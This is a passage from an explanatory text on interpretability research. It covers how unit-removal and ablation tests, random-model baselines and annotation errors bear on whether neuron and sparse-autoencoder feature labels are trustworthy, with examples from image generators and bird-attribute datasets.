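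A stricter test would use the unit's name to predict, before the unit is removed, which classes will lose accuracy. If the unit detects snow, removing it should lower accuracy on classes such as "igloo" and "ice shelf" but not on white interiors. If it detects white surfaces, accuracy should fall on both.

Bau and colleagues tested labels by removing units from an image generator trained on pictures of churches. They ranked the units by their IoU with "tree" and removed the top 20. The area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. The effect matched the label, which had been assigned before the units were removed. However, the labels came from a segmentation model. If the same model also measured the remaining trees, a mistake such as counting hedges as trees would affect both the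 choice of units and the result.

Removing a correctly named unit can also have no effect, because other units perform the same function. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how the unit affects the output, and suggest that a unit may need one of each. Removal directly tests explanations of a unit's effect on the output, but only indirectly tests explanations of what activates it.

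*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* (2024) adapted removal to SAEs on language models by introducing Targeted Probe Perturbation. The test removes the features that matter most for one concept and checks whether a probe for that concept becomes less accurate while probes for similar concepts do not.

This test also needs careful baselines. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) compared SAEs from a trained language model with SAEs from a randomly initialised version of it, and this was the only test on which the trained model's SAEs did not generally do better. *SAEBench* cautions that the changes are hard to compare because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on editing a model's behaviour, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A successful intervention is therefore not enough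 to show that an SAE has found a meaningful feature.

### What each check rules out

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What remains possible | Annotation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | The average match comes only from having many features to choose from | The features follow something that accompanies the concept | The same labels as the original score |
| Edited pairs | The features follow the unchanged background | They respond to a side effect of the edit | Labels to choose the features, people to check the edits |
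| Units of known function | The metric often prefers wrong explanations | The metric works less well on hidden units | Labels for the correct and the wrong explanations |
| Unit removal | The network does not use the unit | The unit responds to something other than its name | Class labels to measure the damage, concept labels to name the unit |

All four rely on annotation somewhere, and mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of features to the CUB attribute "upperparts colour: orange". Three of the four photographs that activated the group most showed birds without that label, because their orange was on the underparts. The group seems to detect orange plumage anywhere on the bird. If an edit turned the back of an orange-bellied bird orange, the group would already be active, so the edit could not switch it on. The low score would correctly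 count against "orange upperparts" as a description of the group, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the group does not respond to colour at all.

Edits and interventions are more informative together. Researchers could edit the snow out of photographs of ski resorts and check whether the "snow" unit stops firing and the network assigns a lower probability to "ski resort". They could then restore the unit's original activation while the network processes the edited photographs. If the probability recovers, the unit carries information about snow that the network uses. If it doesn't, the network probably relies on other units to recognise snow, even if this one detects snow perfectly.
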